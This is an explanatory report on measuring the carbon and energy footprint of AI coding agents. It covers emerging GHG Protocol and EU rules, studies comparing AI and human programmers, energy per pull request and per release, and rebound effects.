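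Grid averages don't include gas generators at data centres, so using them understates the emissions of AI that runs on that power. Watershed cites an estimate that about 30% of planned data-centre capacity in the United States will come with its own generation, nearly three-quarters of it gas. In Llopis-Garcia's method, replacing the grid emission factor with 640 grams per kWh for on-site gas doubles the footprint of a mid-class model in the eastern United States.

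### The GHG Protocol's revision

The consultation on scope 2 closed in January 2026 with nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries. The GHG Protocol (2026) reports that opinions varied widely on how to count purchases of renewable energy. Its working group is now considering several approaches, so hourly matching is still a proposal.

The GHG Protocol plans to merge its corporate standards, including those for scopes 2 and 3, with ISO's equivalent. It plans to release the joint draft for consultation in the second quarter of 2027 and expects to publish the final version in the fourth quarter of 2028. KPMG advises companies to keep using the current standards in the meantime.

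One proposal would divide a company's report into three parts: physical emissions, emissions linked to certificates and similar contracts, and the estimated effects of the company's actions. The GHG Protocol says this proposal has strong support. A company could then publish attributional and consequential figures side by side without choosing one as the true total.

The drafts for scope 3 would also affect purchased AI. The GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Standard Revisions* (2026), a progress report from March, includes three relevant changes:

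- **Data quality:** companies would have to show separately how much of their scope 3 total comes from each type of data. The spending and token estimates for the 50 developers could then no longer disappear into one total.
- **Minimum coverage:** companies would have to include at least 95% of the scope 3 emissions that the standard requires them to count.
- **Suppliers' totals:** a customer could take a share of a supplier's company-wide emissions only if the supplier's business is homogeneous. This would probably rule out taking a share of Amazon's total, which includes parcel deliveries, to estimate the footprint of a model call.

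Under the 95% rule, the choice of method could determine whether a firm has to count its coding agents. Suppose the software firm's other required scope 3 emissions are 900 tonnes. The agents would then make up 0.2% of the total by Llopis-Garcia's mid-class estimate and 5.4% by Watershed's default, and the firm could leave them out only under the first estimate. A firm would therefore have to estimate these emissions before it could justify excluding them.

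No published draft has specific rules for cloud or AI services. According to Llopis-Garcia, the scope 3 working group has discussed digital products, and its meeting papers mention energy per AI token as a possible measure and suggest that AI may need more detailed methods. These discussions concern the use of products a company sells (category 11), so they are more relevant to AI developers than to their customers.

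### What the law requires

Reporting laws require a company's total emissions for the year, and the EU's AI Act requires a figure for a model's energy use. No law covered here requires a figure per token, prompt or task.

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption. They must make the documentation available to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, but not to customers. Llopis-Garcia thinks the requirement mainly concerns training, because it appears next to the rules on training time and computing power, but this isn't explicit in the text. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose "systemic risk" under the Act. Developers of models on the market before the rules took effect have until August 2027 to comply. An amendment in July 2026 left the requirement unchanged.

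Under the EU's sustainability reporting rules, companies with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million must report their emissions in each significant scope 3 category if climate change is material to their business. Where applicable, they should also list purchased cloud computing and data-centre services, which would include AI services, as a separate item within category 1. Once member states have adopted the rules, suppliers with up to 1,000 employees can refuse customers' requests for scope 3 data for these reports.

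California's Senate Bill 253, which became law in 2023, applies to companies that do business in the state and have revenues above $1 billion. It requires them to report scope 1 and 2 emissions from 2026 and scope 3 emissions from 2027. In July 2026, the state's Air Resources Board was still developing the programme, according to the GHG Protocol. The law has no separate requirement for AI.

The federal Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026 is only a bill, so it doesn't require anyone to report anything. A 2024 bill of the same name would have ordered a study of AI's environmental effects and set up a voluntary reporting system.

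In April 2026, the European Commission opened a consultation on how to measure the energy use and emissions of AI models and systems, and on a possible energy label for them. Llopis-Garcia expects any resulting figure to be per model. The software firm could use such a figure instead of the class average, but would still need its own token counts to calculate its emissions.

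## Comparisons between AI and human programmers

Token counts and energy factors show how much energy a coding assistant uses, but not whether a programmer working alone would have used more or less. Studies that compare a model with a person have reached opposite results, partly because they count very different things for the person.

### Contest problems with and without GPT-4

*Comparative Analysis of Carbon Footprint in Manual vs. LLM-Assisted Code Development* (Cheung, Kaul and colleagues, 2025) compared manual programming with OpenAI's GPT-4 on 12 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. A solution had to pass all of a problem's tests. GPT-4 had up to five queries to find one. If it failed, a person gave it a hint and it had up to three more. The researchers ran the procedure three times. GPT-4's footprint averaged about 33 times that of manual programming, and it never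 fully solved six of the 12 problems. The footprint ratio means little for those six, because GPT-4 didn't deliver the functional unit.

Cheung and colleagues counted only a laptop's electricity, about 4 watts, for the human programmer. They assumed that each query to the model used 11 watt-hours, 80% of which was the query's share of the energy used to train the model. One query therefore used as much energy as a person programming for 2.7 hours.

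Both inputs favour the person. Four watts is very little for a laptop in use, and Hausfather put his at 50. A 50-watt laptop would lower the ratio from 33 to about 2.7. Leaving out training, which had already happened before anyone sent a query, would lower it further to about 0.5, so GPT-4 would have the smaller footprint. (This assumes that the queries made up nearly all of the model's total.)

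GPT-4 is also long out of date. Ruf and colleagues estimated that GPT-5.3-codex used 29 watt-hours per attempt, about as much as 13 of the GPT-4 queries without their share of training. But GPT-5.3-codex solved 81% of its problems, which came from real software projects.

### Writing and illustration

An earlier study, *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI* (Tomlinson, Black and colleagues, 2024), found that AI emitted far less carbon than people did. The researchers used published figures to calculate the emissions of a 250-word page and of one illustration, with ChatGPT and the open model BLOOM as the AI writers and DALL-E 2 and Midjourney as the AI illustrators. They ran no trials and did not test quality. They assumed that the AI's output was good enough for the job and left out revisions, which they expected both human and AI work to need.

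"The Carbon Emissions of Writing and Illustrating Are Lower for AI than for Humans" estimates a person's emissions from national emissions per head. A US resident causes about 15 tonnes of CO2e a year, or 1.7 kg an hour, day and night. At that rate, a writer who produces 300 words an hour is assigned about 1,400 grams for the 50 minutes a 250-word page takes, and an illustrator about 5,500 grams for the 3.2 hours an image takes. The paper puts an AI query at about 2 grams. It estimates that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less per page and 310 to 2,900 times less per image, with residents of India at the low end of both ranges.

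A 75-watt laptop would emit only 27 grams in the 50 minutes. That is still 12 times as much as a ChatGPT query, so counting the laptop alone would shrink AI's advantage in this study but not reverse it.

*Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models* (Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison for a 500-word page and the open model Llama 3 70B, again without testing quality. It excluded the training of both the model and the person, and left out the laptop to avoid counting its electricity twice. The model emitted 15 grams. The person emitted 800 grams if the share covered only emissions from electricity, and 2,700 grams if it covered all emissions. The energy gap depended even more on what was counted. The person used 44 times as much energy as the model based on home electricity, and about 860 times as much based on all the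 primary energy a US resident uses.

The comparison also depends on what the AI replaces. Tomlinson told UC Irvine (2023) that AI is "a train wreck" next to a word processor, but that it does the work of a human collaborator. A code-completion tool is closer to a word processor's spell checker, whereas a coding agent does work that a colleague might otherwise do.

### One problem, five footprints for the person

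Suppose a programmer solves a problem in half an hour, and a model solves it with six queries of 11 watt-hours each. On a grid that emits 400 grams per kWh, the model's footprint is 26 grams. The office figure in the table is invented. The shares of national emissions are based on Tomlinson and colleagues' figures.

| Counted for the person | Grams CO2e in half an hour | Person's footprint ÷ model's |
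|---|---|---|
| Laptop at 4 watts | 0.8 | 0.03 |
| Laptop at 50 watts | 10 | 0.4 |
| Laptop at 50 watts and 200 watts for the office | 50 | 1.9 |
| Share of India's emissions per head | 110 | 4 |
| Share of US emissions per head | 860 | 32 |

The person's footprint varies by a factor of about 1,000 across the rows, although the work is the same in each. The model's footprint appears 33 times larger than the person's in the first row and 32 times smaller in the last.

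The share of national emissions assigned to an hour of human work also depends on which hours are counted. Tomlinson and colleagues divided a person's annual emissions by all 8,760 hours in a year. Dividing by the 2,080 hours of a full-time job would give 7.2 kg per hour for a US resident, about four times as much.

### Emissions that continue anyway

A programmer eats, heats a home and travels whether or not she writes the code. If an agent writes it instead, her emissions of 1.7 kg an hour continue, and only the laptop and perhaps some office lighting are switched off. The last row of the table should therefore not be read as a saving of more than 800 grams.

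But an attributional assessment divides up existing impacts rather than measuring savings. In the bakery example, it assigns part of the energy for warming up the oven to the bread and part to the pastries, although giving up either product would not save that energy. An analyst may likewise assign part of a person's emissions to that person's work. Ren and colleagues argue that an employer rents part of an employee's life and pays a salary that supports all of it, so the accounts should include the impacts of that life during working hours.

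This defence makes the method permissible, but it is hard to apply consistently. Standard assessments already assign the emissions from making a loaf of bread to the loaf. If they are also assigned to the code written by the person who ate it, the footprints of all products add up to more than the world emits. Tomlinson and colleagues also counted emissions from the writer's life but not from the lives of the engineers who built the AI, an omission they compare to leaving out the writer's parents. The analogy is weak because a company employs those engineers to produce the model, just as a client pays the writer to produce the page. A fair comparison would include emissions from the lives of both the writer and the engineers, or of neither.

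A programmer who uses an agent still spends time on the task. Tomlinson and colleagues calculate that a US resident who takes a minute to write a prompt and four seconds to wait for the answer accounts for 30 grams, about 15 times the AI's own footprint. When the analyst counts living emissions, the result therefore depends almost entirely on how much time the assistant saves. Hausfather's median session with Claude Code used an estimated 600 watt-hours, or about 200 grams on the average US grid. If the analyst counts his per-person share of national emissions, that session has a lower footprint than manual work if it saves more than seven minutes. If only his 50-watt laptop counts, it has to save more than 12 hours.

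### What changes when a programmer uses an assistant

A consequential assessment would compare total emissions with and without the assistant. Suppose an agent uses 200 watt-hours and cuts a two-hour task on a 50-watt laptop to half an hour. If the programmer then shuts the laptop down for the day, it uses 75 watt-hours less, and total electricity use rises by 125 watt-hours. If she spends the other 90 minutes on three more such tasks, the laptop uses as much electricity as it would have without the agent, and the agent uses 800 watt-hours, but the company gets four finished tasks instead of one. If the company cuts her job, it may need less office space, but the emissions from her daily life continue.

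The energy used to run the finished software also matters, since it may run for years. *Do LLMs Dream of Energy-Efficient Code?* (Di Bernardo, Capozzi and colleagues, 2026) found that code written by language models used more energy to run, on average, than code written by people. Programs from the best model used about 50% more. For a service that uses 2,000 kWh a year with human-written code, that would add 1,000 kWh, nearly as much as Hausfather's agents use in a year. However, the best model was GPT-3.5-turbo, which is several generations old, so the 50% may not apply to current agents. Larger models such as GPT-4o improved their programs when given measurements from a profiler, a tool that shows where a program spends its resources, but still did worse than people.

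Whether programmers use the saved time to produce more is better documented. Two studies from 2026 measured output, although neither measured energy.

### Energy per pull request

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer submits for review before it joins the shared code.

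Each active developer submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes did not rise. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers did not raise the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

Spending on Claude Code, a rough indicator of its energy use, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Spending per pull request therefore rose about 12-fold, from roughly $1.60 to $19. At Couch's factor of 78 watt-hours per dollar, energy per pull request would have risen from about 0.13 to 1.5 kWh. Price is a poor proxy for energy, and the models also changed over those months. But energy per pull request would have stayed constant only if energy per dollar had fallen by more than 90%.

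The 1.5 kWh is an average over all pull requests, including those the developers would have submitted without AI. He and colleagues estimate AI's effect on the company's output as a range, from about 1.5-fold to 2.09-fold, because output also rose among developers who were not using the tools. By that range, AI added 14 to 23 pull requests per developer in April 2026. Dividing the month's estimated 67 kWh among only those additional pull requests gives 2.9 to 4.8 kWh each, two to three times the average.

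The following table adds the human programmer, assuming 160 working hours a month, a 50-watt laptop and the average US grid. It counts AI use in early 2025 as zero because the company had no data on AI spending for that period.

| Kilograms of CO2e | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Per pull request, laptop and Claude Code | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| Per pull request, share of US emissions and Claude Code | 12.9 | 6.7 |
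| Per developer per month, laptop and Claude Code | 2.7 | 25.5 |
| Per developer per month, share of US emissions and Claude Code | 274 | 297 |

Emissions per pull request more than quadruple if the programmer's living emissions are excluded and fall by almost half if they are included. The monthly total rises by 23 kg either way, because living emissions are the same before and after the programmer starts using AI. A company that wants to know how its use of AI has changed emissions therefore needs the increase in the total.

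The pull requests may also differ in quality in ways that reverts don't capture. The share that received a human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Automated reviews also use energy, and the Claude Code figures may not include all of it. The company did not limit its developers' AI spending and had many new projects, where AI helped most, so He and colleagues regard its gains as an upper bound rather than typical of the industry.

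### Energy per release

More code does not necessarily mean more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The middle column of the table gives the combined effect of completion tools, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. The last column, calculated from the middle one, shows how much of each activity went into one release, a numbered version that the developer publishes for others to use.

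| Measure of output | Multiple after adopting AI | Multiple per release |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 | 13.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Releases | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Suppose an agent's energy use is proportional to the number of commits, at 0.5 kWh each, and a developer who used to make 100 commits and 10 releases a year now makes 280 commits and 13 releases with it. The agent uses 140 kWh a year, or about 11 kWh per release. This is 2.2 times the 5 kWh per release it would use at the old ratio of commits to releases. If the developer would have made ten of those releases without the agent, its energy use comes to 47 kWh for each of the three additional releases.

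Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to steps people still carry out, such as reviewing changes and preparing a launch. Faster coding adds little if finished code waits for a reviewer.

In their data from four app marketplaces, the number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's App Store and hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four. If the functional unit is software that somebody uses, the additional coding has so far produced almost no additional units in these marketplaces. The apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, which accounts for a lot of programming.

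### Rebound

When a service becomes more efficient, it usually becomes cheaper or quicker too, and people use more of it. This rebound effect cancels part of the expected saving, or all of it:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

Suppose a team gives an agent 1,000 tasks a month at 100 watt-hours each, using 100 kWh. A new model halves the energy per task, so the expected saving is 50 kWh. If the team then runs 1,600 tasks, it uses 80 kWh and saves only 20 kWh, a rebound of 60%. If it runs 2,500 tasks, it uses 125 kWh, which is 25 kWh more than with the old model and a rebound of 150%.

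Tomlinson and colleagues warn that rebound could greatly increase demand for AI, and suggest that the time people save may have its own environmental impact. Ren and colleagues expect rebound to shape how companies adopt language models. Both groups present these effects as conjecture and did not measure them.

Growth in use is well documented, but it doesn't by itself show rebound. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code per developer rose 20-fold in ten months. Developers there had no spending limit, so a lower price per token would have given them little direct reason to use more. The company's target, the arrival of a new tool and the release of better models could all explain the growth. Google's electricity use also rose while the energy used per median prompt fell 33-fold, but its total electricity use covers much more than AI prompts.

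Rebound also requires an initial saving. If an assistant uses more electricity per pull request than the laptop time it replaces, as the estimate for April 2026 suggests, every additional pull request adds to total electricity use. The concept is more useful for comparing one generation of agents with the next. A provider could measure rebound by moving some customers to a more efficient model, keeping similar customers on the old one, and comparing how many tasks each group runs and how much electricity those tasks use.
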